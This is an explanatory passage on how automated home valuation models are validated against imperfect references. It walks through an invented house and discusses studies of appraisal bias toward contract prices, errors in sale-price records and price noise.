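# Validating AI systems without reliable ground truth: home valuation and other contested human judgments

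## How homes are valued, and what a valuation model is supposed to estimate

An automated valuation model (AVM) is a computer model that estimates a property's value from data, without an appraiser's judgment. Statistical models of land value date to at least 1922, and companies have sold AVMs widely since the late 1980s (Brown and Engler, 2023, *Governing the Ascendancy of Automated Valuation Models*, Brookings Institution). Mortgage lenders use AVMs alongside appraisals and sometimes in place of them. Websites such as Zillow publish AVM estimates, and local governments use AVMs to set property taxes.

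Before relying on such a model, somebody has to validate it, which means finding out how far its estimates can be trusted and for what purpose. Nobody has the ground truth for home values, meaning the correct answer for each home, so validators compare the model's estimates with a reference, a measure that stands in for the correct answer. The usual references are an appraiser's opinion and the price at which the home sold, and either can be wrong. People who test chatbots have the same problem when their only graders are human raters who disagree with each other.

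### Six numbers for one house

Take an invented three-bedroom house in a mid-sized American town, whose owner sells it in early summer.

| Number | Who produces it | When | This house |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AVM estimate | A website, a lender or a model vendor | Continuously; here, a week before listing | $396,000 |
| List price | The seller, usually with an agent | On listing | $420,000 |
| Contract price | Buyer and seller | When the seller accepts an offer | $415,000 |
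| Appraisal | A licensed appraiser, for the buyer's lender | Between contract and closing | $415,000 |
| Sale price | Buyer and seller | At closing | $410,000 |
| Assessment | The local tax office | On the tax office's own schedule | $372,000 |

The list price is only what the seller asks. Zillow (2026) reported that 30.8% of US homes sold above list price in June 2026, while 27.1% of listings in July had a price cut. In this case the seller asks $420,000 and accepts $415,000 from a buyer who also wants the seller to pay $12,000 toward closing costs, which is called a sales concession.

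The lender orders an appraisal only at this point. The federal banking rule, eCFR's *Subpart C—Appraisals* (1990), defines an appraisal as a qualified appraiser's written, independent and impartial opinion of market value on a specific date. The rule requires no appraisal for a home loan of $400,000 or less, and this buyer is borrowing $328,000. Lenders order one anyway, mostly because they want to be able to sell the loan to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy most US mortgages and have usually required an appraisal. That requirement is loosening, and under Fannie Mae's *Value Acceptance* (2026) the company will accept the value the lender submits for some homes below $1 million, generally if an earlier appraisal of the same home is on file. The validator then has no new appraisal of that home to compare with the model's estimate.

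An inspection then turns up a worn roof, the parties knock off $5,000, and the sale closes at $410,000.

For a tax assessment, a tax office values all the homes in its area together, as of a set date that may be well before any particular sale. The law may cap the result or define it as something other than market value, so the International Association of Assessing Officers' draft *Standard on Ratio Studies* (2026) asks tax offices to make clear which kind of value they are testing. In Wales, the Valuation Office Agency's *How model assisted valuation delivers large-scale property valuations* describes using an AVM to value 1.5 million homes, each of which is then placed in a tax band. An error that leaves a home in the right band doesn't change the owner's tax bill, so the agency's human valuers concentrate on homes near the band boundaries.

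### How appraisers and models arrive at a figure

*The Architecture of Trust* (Teikari, Jarrell and colleagues, 2025) lists the three textbook methods of appraisal. An appraiser can estimate a home's value from the sales of similar homes, from the cost of building the same structure (less depreciation, plus the value of the land), or from the income the property would earn. For an ordinary house, appraisers rely mostly on comparable sales, and Fannie Mae requires at least three that have closed.

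Suppose the first comparable sold for $395,000 and has one bathroom fewer than the home being appraised. The appraiser judges that local buyers pay about $12,000 for a bathroom and adjusts the price up to $407,000. The second sold for $425,000 but has a garage, which the appraiser values at $15,000, so the adjusted price is $410,000. The third is nearly identical and sold for $419,000. These prices leave the appraiser room to choose any value between $407,000 and $419,000. The appraiser settles on $415,000, which is also the contract price. The appraiser had seen that price, and appraisers who know the contract price often choose exactly that value.

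An AVM replaces the three sales with thousands. In the traditional type, the hedonic model, the developer fits an equation such as

log(price) = a + b₁ × floor area + b₂ × bathrooms + … + location effect + month effect + error

to past sales, choosing the coefficients that bring the fitted prices closest to the recorded ones. The coefficients do the job of the appraiser's adjustments. To value an unsold home, the developer feeds in its characteristics and reads off the price. Many current AVMs swap the equation for decision trees or neural networks, which can capture, say, a bathroom that adds more value in one district than in another. Zillow's model, the Zestimate, is a neural network that draws on tax records and on feeds from hundreds of listing services.

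Some models also use comparable sales, as appraisers do. The Valuation Office Agency's *Automated Valuation Model* describes how the Welsh system first predicts a home's price and then finds the closest comparable homes that have sold. If the model predicted too low a price for those homes, the system raises its estimate for the home in question. It also scores the reliability of each estimate and ranks batches of homes for manual review.

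A model can only use what is in the data. In *How Accurate Is a Zestimate?*, Firks (2026), an Illinois real estate agent, names the condition of the house as the biggest source of disagreement between the Zestimate and an agent's figure. An agent has an interest in that answer, but it fits with Teikari and colleagues' report that AVMs do well on routine homes in active markets and quickly become less accurate on unusual homes, in markets with few sales, and when prices move fast.

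Lenders consider replacing appraisers with automated valuation models (AVMs) partly because appraisers make mistakes. If a validator scores an AVM against appraisals, every disagreement counts as the model's mistake, even when the appraiser was wrong, and a model that reproduced every appraisal, including the errors, would get a perfect score. Scoring against sale prices avoids this problem, but sale prices are negotiated, and a seller's hurry, a concession or a published AVM estimate may have affected them.

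### Stating the target

Which reference is better depends on what the model is supposed to estimate, so the validator has to write that down first. Published descriptions tend to treat several targets as one, although for the invented house these targets differ by tens of thousands of dollars. Brown and Engler describe the output of an AVM as a predicted sale price that estimates market value. The federal AVM rule, Federal Register's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024), in effect since October 2025, covers models that lenders use to determine "collateral worth", and the six agencies that issued it say they use "worth" and "value" interchangeably.

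The banking rule defines market value as the "most probable price which a property should bring" in an open and competitive market, under five conditions. Buyer and seller have typical motives, both are well informed, the home has had reasonable time on the market, the buyer pays in cash or on comparable terms, and no special financing or concession affects the price. This is a price in a hypothetical sale. Fannie Mae's *Definition of Market Value* (2025) uses almost the same words and has appraisers adjust comparable sales for concessions by their effect on the price, which may differ from their dollar amount. If buyers in this town pay about $8,000 more when the seller contributes $12,000, a house that sold for $410,000 with that contribution has a market value of $402,000.

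According to *Market Value* (2018), an *Appraisal Journal* article, the appraisal profession's standard terminology in 1975 still defined market value as the "highest price", which for most homes would be higher than the value under the current definition.

The **most probable sale price** is a forecast of the price that will be recorded, on whatever terms are usual in that market. It can exceed market value across a whole district. Fannie Mae notes that even where large concessions are typical of a market segment, sale prices can reflect more than the value of the real estate. If $410,000 is the most probable price on the usual terms in this town, that is the target for a model fitted to raw sale prices. Zillow describes a target between the most probable sale price and market value, the price a home would fetch "if sold for its full value", and excludes foreclosure sales and sales between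 relatives.

**A lender's safe value.** A lender wants to know what the house will be worth if the borrower stops paying years from now. The European Union has adopted criteria for this from Basel 3.1, the international accord on bank capital; the United Kingdom decided against them. Crosby (2026) explains in *Basel 3.1 prudently conservative valuation criteria* that the valuation must exclude expected price rises, must allow for the chance that today's price is well above what the market can sustain over the life of the loan, and may never exceed market value. Crosby, who wrote the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors' guidance on this, wants regulators or lenders to derive the adjustment from long-run trends across a country or region, because individual valuers would reach inconsistent answers. If prices around the invented house are 10% above their long-run trend, a lender applying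 these criteria would value it at about $365,000.

Some European countries also use an older measure, mortgage lending value, mainly for property that backs covered bonds (bonds secured by a pool of mortgages). It rests on a "prudent assessment of the future marketability of the property". *Bank lending valuations and mortgage lending value* (Crosby, 2025) treats it as a separate kind of value with its own rules, so a validator cannot calculate it by subtracting a percentage from market value.

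**Value without discrimination.** Brown and Engler argue that an AVM could predict sale prices in minority neighborhoods perfectly and still carry forward the effects of redlining, the old practice of refusing mortgages in Black neighborhoods. This could happen, they say, because the model learns from past prices and takes location as an input. Someone with this worry would want the model to estimate what the home would be worth if nobody had discriminated. This value can't be observed in any sale, so it has to be calculated from an estimate of how much discrimination has taken off. If that estimate is 8% of this house's value, the figure is about $437,000.

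Here is how the AVM's estimate of $396,000 does against each target:

| Target | Value of the house | Error of the $396,000 estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Market value | $402,000 | −1.5% |
| Most probable sale price | $410,000 | −3.4% |
| Lender's safe value | $365,000 | +8.5% |
| Value without discrimination | $437,000 | −9.4% |

This is a very good estimate of market value. A lender bound by the European criteria would find it dangerously high, because it makes the $328,000 loan look like 83% of the home's value when it is really 90%. For an owner who wants to borrow against a house that discrimination has devalued, the same estimate is too low. Retraining cannot fix both problems, since one calls for a lower number and the other for a higher one. Even with the two closest targets, market value and sale price, a better estimate of one can be a worse estimate of the other. If the developer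 improves the model until it predicts the sale price of $410,000 exactly, its estimate of market value goes from 1.5% too low to 2% too high.

Teikari and colleagues take a more radical objection from the valuation theorist Mooya, who argues that market value is not a determinate, knowable quantity because real property markets never meet the conditions the theory assumes. A validator does not have to settle this and can read "most probable price" as a statement about the spread of prices the same house would fetch if it could sell many times on the same day. An actual sale gives only one price from that spread, so even a model that estimated the spread exactly would miss most individual sale prices by some margin.

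### Basic accuracy measures

The usual measures all start from the percentage error of each estimate:

error = (estimate − reference) ÷ reference

The median absolute percentage error is the middle error when the errors are ranked by size, ignoring their signs. The share within 10% is the proportion of homes whose error is no larger than 10% in either direction. The mean signed error is the average error with the signs kept, so a positive result means the model values homes too high on average.

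The table has five invented homes, with two possible references for each. Home A is the house from above.

| Home | AVM estimate | Sale price | Error against sale price | Appraisal | Error against appraisal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $396,000 | $410,000 | −3.4% | $415,000 | −4.6% |
| B | $212,000 | $200,000 | +6.0% | $205,000 | +3.4% |
| C | $294,000 | $300,000 | −2.0% | $300,000 | −2.0% |
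| D | $598,000 | $650,000 | −8.0% | $640,000 | −6.6% |
| E | $180,000 | $150,000 | +20.0% | $165,000 | +9.1% |

The absolute errors against sale prices are 2.0%, 3.4%, 6.0%, 8.0% and 20.0%, so the median absolute percentage error is 6.0%. Four of the five estimates (80%) are within 10% of the sale price. The signed errors add up to +12.6%, so their mean is +2.5%.

That mean is positive, which suggests that the model overvalues homes, only because of home E. Without home E, the mean is −1.9%. The model undervalues three of the five homes, and its five estimates total $30,000 less than the five prices. The median has the opposite weakness, since it would still be 6.0% if the estimate for home E were 60% too high. Vendors mostly advertise an average or median error, and Brown and Engler object that such a figure hides how errors divide between over- and undervaluation and how they vary by area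 and price.

A single error figure for a valuation model can hide large differences between groups of homes. Zillow reported that in July 2025 its Zestimate had a median error of 1.83% for homes on the market and 7.01% for homes not on the market. The estimate was within 10% of the sale price for 95% of the listed homes and 63% of the unlisted ones. Firks quotes medians of 1.78% and 7.20% for August 2026. Much of the gap comes from listing data, which the model can use once a home is for sale. Among unlisted homes, the median error ranged from 4.54% in Nevada to 12.03% in Vermont.

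The model looks clearly better when we score the same five estimates against the appraisals. The median absolute percentage error falls to 4.6%, all five estimates are within 10%, and the mean signed error is −0.1%.

The reason is reference error, the difference between the reference and the true value it stands for. In dollars,

measured error = model's true error − reference error

If the target is market value, the model's estimate for home A is $6,000 too low. The sale price is $8,000 too high, so a validator who uses it as the reference measures an error of −$14,000. The appraisal is $13,000 too high, so using it gives a measured error of −$19,000. The model's error can be separated from the reference's here only because the house is invented and its market value of $402,000 is known. For a real house, the validator has only the measured error and needs other evidence to determine how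 much of it comes from the reference.

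## Checking the human appraisal as a reference

Fannie Mae's *Opportunities to Improve the Value of Appraisals* (2016) reports that more than 90% of the appraisals US lenders order for home purchases come in at or above the contract price. It adds that it is not clear how much of a check on risk such appraisals provide. If appraisers ignored the contract price, roughly half of their values would be below it, since some buyers overpay and others get a bargain. Before scoring an automated valuation model against purchase appraisals, a validator therefore has to find out whether those appraisals estimate the home's value or follow the contract price.

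### The pile-up at the contract price

In *An empirical analysis of property appraisal and mortgage redlining*, Cho and Megbolugbe (1996) found the same pattern in more than 600,000 loans that Fannie Mae bought in 1993. The appraisal exactly equaled the purchase price in over 30% of cases and was lower in about 5%. Their data covered only completed purchases, which hides low appraisals because some deals collapse after one and in others the parties cut the price.

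*Appraising Home Purchase Appraisals* (Calem, Lambie-Hanson and colleagues, 2018) avoids most of these problems by using 1.3 million mortgage applications from 2013 to 2015, including applications that never became loans, and the contract price from before any renegotiation. Close to 30% of the appraisals still equaled the contract price exactly, and only 6% were below it. Of all appraisals, 25.6% were above the contract price by no more than 1%, while 0.7% were below it by no more than 1%. If appraisers had merely rounded to the contract price when they were close, that would have reduced the number of appraisals on both sides.

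Calem and colleagues explain this with a model of the appraiser's incentives. The appraiser has a best estimate of the value, *a*, knows the contract price, *v*, and has to choose a figure to report, *r*. Lenders must base the loan on the lower of the price and the appraised value, so a report below *v* may kill the deal, at a cost of *b* per unit of shortfall. A report above *a* leaves the lender with a riskier loan than it realizes, and this cost grows with the square of the overstatement. The appraiser picks the *r* that minimizes

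b(v − r) + d(r − a)²

The minimum is at r = a + b/2d. An appraiser whose best estimate is below the contract price inflates it by a fixed margin, but never above the contract price, because there is nothing to gain beyond it. An appraiser whose estimate is at or above the contract price reports it unchanged.

Suppose the margin is 5% and the contract price is $415,000, as for the invented house. An appraiser who thinks the house is worth $425,000 reports $425,000, and one who thinks it is worth $380,000 reports about $399,000. Every appraiser whose best estimate is between about $395,000 and $415,000 reports $415,000, so a validator who finds that figure in the file can't tell what the appraiser's estimate was. Calem and colleagues call this information loss.

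Mortgage insurance costs step up when a loan exceeds 80%, 85%, 90% or 95% of the home's value, so a slightly low appraisal hurts most when the buyer has borrowed right up to one of these thresholds. (The buyer of the invented house is borrowing $328,000, so any appraisal below $410,000 would have pushed the loan over 80%.) The model therefore predicts that low appraisals will be rarest at the thresholds. Calem and colleagues found them in 5% of applications at the thresholds and 9% elsewhere. Buyers at a threshold are often short of cash and may bid less, which would also make low appraisals rarer, but the researchers estimated that this effect was too small to explain the difference.

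*Appraisals, Transaction Incentives, and Smoothing* raises another possible mechanism, which is that appraisers may have to do extra work to justify a low appraisal. Reforms in 2009 barred lenders from pressing appraisers for a value. The share of appraisals at or above the purchase price fell from 98% in 2007 to 94% in 2009, but was back at 96% by 2015.

### The same house appraised twice

Bunching shows that the contract price affects appraisals, but not by how much, because nobody sees the value the appraiser would have reported without it. Eriksen, Fout and colleagues (2016), in *Contract Price Confirmation Bias*, studied homes that also had a blind value, made without knowledge of the contract price. Fannie Mae had acquired these homes through foreclosure and hired a local appraiser to value each one before marketing it. Once a buyer had signed a contract and applied for a mortgage,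 the buyer's lender ordered another appraisal from an appraiser who was given the contract.

The researchers matched the two reports for 8,533 homes between 2012 and 2015. Nobody had altered the homes in between, and the two appraisals were less than six months apart (81.6 days on average). The sample included pairs whether or not the loan went through, which kept low appraisals from dropping out.

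| | Blind appraiser | Appraiser who knew the contract price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparable sales used, on average | 6.4 | 3.8 |
| Average price of the comparables, relative to contract (median) | +6.4% | +5.9% |
| The same after adjustments (median) | +1.1% | +3.9% |
| Appraised value, relative to contract (median) | −1.8% | +1.8% |
| Appraised values within 10% of contract | 60.6% | 84.3% |
| At or above contract | 44.7% | 92.7% |
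| Exactly equal to contract | 3.0% | 19.2% |

Both the blind and the informed appraisers started from comparables that had sold for more than the foreclosed home. The blind appraisers adjusted away most of that difference, and the informed appraisers much less. The informed values were 5.7% higher on average, or 4.2% higher after allowing for a 1.6% rise in local prices between the two dates. The later journal version of the study reports a gap of 4.2% to 8.3%.

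A validator who judged the two sets of appraisals by their closeness to the contract price would prefer the informed ones, 84.3% of which were within 10% of it, even though those appraisers had already seen the price.

The two appraisers differed in more than whether they knew the contract price. Their clients had different interests, since the blind appraiser worked for Fannie Mae, which was selling the home, and the informed appraiser worked for the lender, which wanted to make a loan. The blind appraiser also used more comparables. The informed appraiser rated the home's condition 0.3 of a grade better on average, on a six-grade scale, and its construction quality 0.1 better. Holding these ratings and the other reported features constant reduces the gap from 4.2% to 3.1%. This test is probably too strict, since a generous condition rating may be one way an appraiser reaches the contract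 price. Fannie Mae may also have used the blind appraisal to set its asking price, which would have moved the contract price closer to the blind value.

Any of these could account for part of the 4.2%, but none explains the pile-up well. A different client or a rising market would shift all the values by a few percent, not land 19.2% of them on the exact contract price. When the informed appraisers' adjusted comparables averaged less than the contract price, they nearly always settled on a value above that average, and otherwise they rarely did. The blind appraisers showed no such change at the contract price.

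The size of the effect for ordinary homes is less certain, because these were foreclosures with an average contract price of $156,359, sold while prices were fairly stable. Among 3.75 million purchase appraisals of all kinds from the same period, 92.4% were at or above the contract price, so appraisers who know that price seem to behave in much the same way elsewhere. But there were no blind appraisals of those homes for comparison.

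### How appraisers reach the contract price

Eriksen, Fout and colleagues (2019), in *The influence of contract prices and relationships on appraisal bias*, traced most of the bias they could identify to the last step of the appraisal, where the appraiser combines the adjusted comparables into one value. The working-paper version, *The Influence of Contract Prices and Relationships on Collateral Valuation*, covers 6.5 million purchase appraisals from 2013 to 2017. A plain average of the adjusted comparables was at or above the contract price for 75% of the homes, while the appraiser's final value was at or above it for 92%. (The paper's headline figure, an additional 23% of appraisals, is this 17-point increase as a proportion of the 75%.) When the plain average was below the contract price, appraisers in 69% of cases gave the higher comparables enough extra weight to reach it, but when the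 average was above the contract price, their weighting brought the value below it in fewer than 0.5% of cases.

The appraiser of the invented house did the same thing. The three adjusted comparables average $412,000, so the appraiser had to give the highest one about 60% of the weight to reach $415,000. That weighting is defensible because the comparable was nearly identical to the house, and nobody could prove bias from this one report. Across millions of reports, however, such reasons explain little of the pattern. Eriksen and colleagues found that appraisers were 73.8 percentage points more likely to exceed the plain average when that average was below the contract price. The difference was still 72.6 points after they allowed for rounding, each appraiser's habits, and whether the nearest or most similar comparable happened to be an expensive one.

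Bias can also enter earlier, when appraisers describe and adjust comparables. In *Appraisal overvaluation*, Mayer and Nothaft (2022) found that appraisers in 2015 and 2016 were more willing to adjust cheap comparables up than expensive ones down. *Attribute misreporting and appraisal bias* presents evidence that when the contract price of the home being appraised exceeded an AVM estimate, some appraisers under-reported the features of a comparable they had used before. This makes the comparable look inferior and justifies a higher value for the home.

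### Is the contract price legitimate evidence?

Appraisers reply that a contract price is evidence of value and that they would be foolish to ignore it. Sacramento Appraisal Blog's *Does knowing the contract price give the appraiser a target value* (2015), by a practicing appraiser, points out that contracts contain valuable information and that Fannie Mae's form requires appraisers to analyze them or explain why they couldn't.

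The reply has some merit, because a buyer and a seller about to commit their own money may know things about the house that no comparable sale reveals. *Price Formation and the Appraisal Function in Real Estate Markets* (Quan and Quigley, 1991) treats a transaction price as a noisy signal from which the appraiser extracts the value. Appraisers can do this because they see many sales, while buyers and sellers trade only occasionally. The best appraisal is then a weighted average of an earlier estimate and the new price. In the original model, according to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, the earlier estimate is the same appraiser's previous valuation of the property. Calem and colleagues apply the rule to a home under contract.

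If the blind estimate and the contract price are both right on average, and their errors are independent, the best weights depend only on the size of the errors:

weight on contract = (blind error)² ÷ [(blind error)² + (contract error)²]

Suppose an appraiser's blind estimate is $300,000, with a typical error (standard deviation) of 7%, and the contract price is $320,000, with an error of 5%. If each figure is weighted by the inverse of its squared error, the contract price gets a weight of 49 ÷ (49 + 25), or 0.66, and the appraiser should report about $313,000. This rule would give a figure within $500 of the contract price only if the blind error were at least about 31%, and then there would be little reason to pay for the appraisal.

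The rule also never moves an estimate past the contract price, so a low estimate gets closer but stays low. In the repeat-appraisal study, 55.3% of the blind values were below contract. Proper updating would have left about half of the informed values below it, even after allowing for the rise in local prices, but only 7.3% were. So the defense can explain why informed appraisals cluster more tightly around the contract price, but not why so few are below it. Cho and Megbolugbe had already concluded that the pattern in their data did not fit weighted averaging.

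Proper updating would also cause fewer problems for a validator. Someone who knew the weights could work back from $313,000 to the blind estimate of $300,000, which is impossible from a report of $320,000. Still, even the $313,000 figure gives the contract price two-thirds of the weight, so if the buyer overpaid, the appraisal will be too high as well. The appraisal and the price then have correlated errors, meaning they tend to err in the same direction on the same homes, and agreement between them overstates accuracy. An appraisal like this may give a lender a good estimate of value and still be a poor independent check on a model trained on sale prices.

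### How far appraisers disagree

Hiding the contract price removes one source of error, but appraisers still disagree with each other. In the repeat appraisals, the two appraisers' figures for the home's living area differed by more than 1% in 59.4% of cases. Teikari and colleagues, describing the same research, report differences of more than 100 square feet in a quarter of cases. The appraisers disagreed on the number of bedrooms in 8.7% of cases.

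The two appraisers gave the same grade for condition in 55.9% of cases and for construction quality in 60.1%. (Teikari and colleagues give much lower figures, 32.3% and 26.2%, but the cross-tabulations in the 2016 working paper reproduce the higher ones.) Chance would produce most of this agreement. About 70% of the homes received the middle grade of "standard tract" for quality, so two appraisers who assigned grades at random in the observed proportions would agree about 55% of the time. For condition, they would agree about 47% of the time. The other appraiser agreed on only 8.0% of the 766 homes that the blind appraiser graded as inexpensive tract housing.

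Eriksen and colleagues' regression implies the typical difference between two appraised values for the same home, which they don't report. The average gap of 5.7% accounts for 10.4% of the variation within pairs, so the root-mean-square difference is 0.057 ÷ √0.104, or about 18%. Subtracting the average gap leaves a standard deviation of about 17%. If the two appraisers' errors were independent and equally large, each had a typical error of about 12% (17% ÷ √2), or $48,000 on a $400,000 house.

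This figure is rough because foreclosed homes are hard to value, a few extreme pairs may have inflated it, and one appraiser in each pair had seen the contract price. It also leaves out any error that both appraisers shared, since a shared error doesn't make their appraisals differ.

### Checks to run

The easiest check is for bunching at the contract price. The validator divides each appraised value by the contract price and counts how many results are exactly 1, just above 1 and just below 1. Appraisers who didn't know the contract price matched it exactly 3.0% of the time, and without bunching the counts just above and just below should be similar. The data must include failed applications and the contract price the appraiser saw, since about twice as many appraisals fall below that price as below the final price. If the files list the comparables, the validator can also calculate their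 unweighted average and check whether appraisers start giving more weight to the higher ones as soon as that average falls below the contract price.

Old results can't replace this check, because the share of appraisals below the contract price changes over time. Hollier (2023), in *FHFA Data Fueling Looks into Appraisal Bias*, reported that it had risen in recent years. The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which oversees Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, publishes appraisal statistics by period and location in its *Uniform Appraisal Dataset*. For purchase loans, these include the share below the contract price, as Liles notes in *Exploring Appraisal Bias Using UAD Aggregate Statistics*. A validator can compare a lender's files with these figures. A rise in low appraisals doesn't prove that appraisers have become more independent, because buyers bidding more aggressively could also cause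 it.

**Blind repeats** measure how much seeing the contract price changes an appraisal. The validator picks homes at random and orders two appraisals of each in the same week, for the same client and with the same instructions. The validator then randomly chooses which appraiser sees the contract. This removes most of the other differences in the Fannie Mae comparison. If the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 17%, about 140 homes give an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of 4%. A second blind appraisal of some of the homes shows how far appraisers disagree when neither knows the price. The blind appraisals may not be fully blind, because the list price is usually public and an appraiser can look it up.

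Appraisers valuing a home for refinancing have no contract price to influence them, but their appraisals may still be a biased reference. Calem and colleagues cite earlier research that found these appraisals more than 5% too high on average, with larger errors at the same loan thresholds.

The validator should also compare results across **appraisers and clients**. Calem and colleagues found that appraisers differed strongly in how often they matched the contract price. Eriksen and colleagues found that when the plain average was below the contract price, appraisers were 3.5 percentage points more likely to reach that price if the lender, the loan officer and the real estate broker were all the ones they worked with most. They were 3.3 points less likely to reach it when an appraisal management company stood between them and the lender. Small samples can mislead, because an appraiser whose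 true rate of exact matches is 30% can easily have a rate anywhere between 14% and 46% in 30 reports.

Even when the bunching is heavy, deleting the exact matches and scoring the model on the rest makes the reference worse, because many of the exact matches replaced low estimates. In the data of Calem and colleagues, about 30 of every 100 appraisals equaled the contract price, 6 were below it and 64 were above. If the 30 were deleted, 91% of the remaining appraisals would be above the contract price, and a sound model would appear to undervalue homes.

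## Checking the sale price as a reference

If appraisers have been following the contract price, a validator can leave them out and score the model against sale prices. The usual argument is that a sale price is a fact, while an appraisal is an opinion. Researchers often do this too. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a paper on property tax assessments, treats the sale price as the home's true value throughout its analysis and calls comparison with sale prices the standard approach, although it lists reasons why price and value may differ.

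A single sale price is weak evidence of a home's value, meaning what it would typically fetch. The invented house sold for $410,000, but if the buyer had found another house a week earlier, the owner might have sold to someone else for $395,000 or $425,000. Some differences between price and value cancel out over many sales and only make every model look less accurate than it is. Others push prices in one direction for a whole type of home or market, and a validator who doesn't know about them will blame the model.

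### Errors in the record

The price in the validator's file may not be what the buyer paid. In *Hidden Errors in Big Data*, Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) compared the records of two large data brokers, ATTOM and Cotality, with county records of single-family homes sold in Cook County, Illinois, from 2018 to 2021. Between 1% and 2% of the matched prices were off by more than 5%, and these errors were typically hundreds of thousands of dollars.

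More than half of ATTOM's wrong prices were almost exactly two-thirds of the county's figure. The likely reason is that brokers calculate a missing price from the transfer tax on the sale. A $3,000 tax at a rate of 1% means a price of $300,000, but a broker who applies another town's rate of 1.5% will record $200,000.

In a test set of 1,000 sales, 10 to 20 of the model's apparent worst misses could be errors of this kind. They would hardly change the median error but could change the mean a lot. Buying a second broker's data is a poor way to catch them, because Smith and colleagues found that when one broker had a price wrong, the other usually had the same wrong price. The county's records were much better. When the researchers looked up the deeds for a sample of the disagreements, the deed matched the county's price in 33 of 37 disagreements with Cotality and 36 of 37 with ATTOM.

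### How much the price of one house varies

Even a correctly recorded price depends partly on chance. Kotova and Zhang (2021), in *Liquidity in Residential Real Estate Markets*, measured this using 11 million sales in 472 US counties between 2000 and 2016. Their equation includes a price level for each house and for each county in each month, and lets homes with different features appreciate at different rates. They treat the part of a sale price that the equation doesn't explain as price noise.

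The standard deviation of this noise was 14.0% in a county at the 10th percentile and 22.7% in one at the 90th, or $56,000 and $91,000 on a $400,000 house. Rochester and Baltimore had nearly the same house prices and selling times, but the noise was 14.1% in Rochester and 27.5% in Baltimore. A model that estimated value equally well in both cities would score much worse in Baltimore.

Some of this may come from changes to the house, since a new kitchen put in between two sales is a good reason for a higher price. Giacoletti checked this in *Idiosyncratic Risk in Housing Markets* with resales in the Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco areas, using permit data to account for remodeling. If unrecorded changes caused most of the variation, the variation should be larger for homes resold after many years, because changes add up. It was about the same size however long the owner had held the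 house, which suggests that it arises mostly at the moment of sale. Market movements add up over time, so the house-specific part fell from as much as 60% of the variation in owners' gains after one year to less than 20% after five.

Kotova and Zhang's figures may still overstate the noise in an ordinary sale. If that noise followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 14%, a model that gave the exact market value of every home would have a median error of about 9.4%. But the Zestimate's median error for homes not on the market was 7.01%. A few extreme sales can raise a standard deviation while barely affecting the median, which probably explains part of the difference.

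Noise also distorts the pattern of errors across prices. Suppose two homes are each worth $400,000 and the model values both correctly. One happens to sell for $440,000, so it appears as an expensive home that the model undervalued. The other sells for $360,000 and appears as a cheap home that the model overvalued. *Fair Property Tax* (2026) warns that noise alone can produce this pattern even when a model is well fitted.

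### Bargaining and the buyer's identity

Some of the apparent noise in sale prices has a cause the parties could name, such as the seller's deadline. A seller with a new job in another city takes an early offer, while one with no deadline waits. Kotova and Zhang estimate that a seller who spends an extra month on the market gets a price about 5% higher, and they cite other estimates from 1.9% to around 11%. A rushed sale doesn't meet the banking rule's conditions for market value, so its price is a poor reference for market value even when it is recorded correctly.

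*Why Market Prices May Not Be the Best Benchmark for Automated Valuation* (2026) argues that influences like these make sale prices the wrong benchmark for an AVM whose target is market value. The paper splits a price into two parts:

price = expected price, given what anyone could know before the sale + effect of the particular buyer

No appraiser or model can predict who the buyer will be, so a gap between the estimate and the sale price is not necessarily a valuation error. The paper therefore recommends comparing AVMs mainly with professional valuations.

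The evidence comes from homes sold in Auckland, New Zealand, in 2024. The researchers compared an AVM's estimates with the sale prices and with the city council's valuations for property tax. They used ChatGPT-4 to infer buyers' gender from their names, which was right about 95% of the time on company directors whose gender was known. In 8,692 sales to people rather than companies, the size of the gap between the AVM's estimate and the sale price varied with the buyers' gender, even after the researchers accounted for features such as the home's floor area and age. They estimated the effect at about 7–9% for buyers of a single gender, relative to mixed groups such as couples. The gap between the AVM's estimate and the council's valuation varied little or not at all with gender.

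The study measures only the size of the gap, not its direction, so it does not show whether men or women pay more. The contrast between prices and council valuations might also reflect differences in renovation quality, on which the researchers had no data. If single buyers more often choose homes in unusually good or bad condition, prices will reflect that condition, but the AVM and the council's valuers may both miss it, and their figures will agree because they make the same error. The paper cites earlier research in which gender differences in price disappeared once the researchers controlled for property features.

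The paper's equation supports the use of sale prices more strongly than its conclusion suggests. It assumes that the buyer effect averages zero, given what people could know before the sale. If so, prices are right on average, and a validator with enough sales can find out whether a model tends to estimate too high or too low. Purchase appraisals are not right on average, since so few of them are below the contract price. A council valuation at least involves no contract price, but a validator would have to show that its errors are independent of the model's. The argument is therefore a good reason not to expect every estimate to match its sale price, but it gives little reason to go back to appraisals.

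Buyer and seller effects don't cancel out when the same kind of person repeatedly buys or sells the same kind of home. In Auckland, the gap between the AVM's estimate and the sale price was much larger for company buyers. If a test set has many company buyers in one district, a validator may mistake the effect of their pricing for a fault in the model. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* mentions differences in negotiating skill, and discrimination can hold down prices across a neighborhood.

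### List prices and competing bids

People's estimates tend to stay close to a number they saw beforehand, which psychologists call anchoring. Northcraft and Neale (1987) tested this by having real estate agents and students tour and appraise a house, giving different participants different list prices. Both groups valued the house more highly when the list price was higher, although the list price should have made no difference.

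A later experiment, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, found an anchoring index of 67% among real estate agents, meaning that their average estimate rose by $6,700 for every $10,000 increase in the number they saw.

The effect on actual sale prices is probably smaller, because buyers are spending their own money and can compare homes for weeks. It is also harder to measure. Sellers of better homes ask for more, so list and sale prices would move together even without anchoring, and a low list price may attract extra bidders who push the sale price back up. If anchoring does affect a sale, a model that uses the list price as an input will predict the sale price better without improving its estimate of the home's value. Published AVM estimates may also anchor buyers and sellers.

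Competition between buyers raises prices by a different route. Suppose five people bid on a house worth $400,000, and each estimates its value with an error that is equally likely to fall anywhere between −10% and +10%. Nobody is biased. If we rank the five estimates from lowest to highest, they will on average be about $373,000, $387,000, $400,000, $413,000 and $427,000. The seller takes the highest bid, so the house sells for 6.7% more than it is worth. Arbuzov, Bei and Shvets (2026), in *Estimated Dynamic Equilibrium Model*, give the general formula:

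expected excess = σ(n − 1) ÷ (n + 1)

Here σ is the largest possible error and n is the number of bidders. With the same 10% errors, the excess is 3.3% for two bidders and 8.2% for ten. Arbuzov and colleagues point out that a model trained on such prices will overestimate values too.

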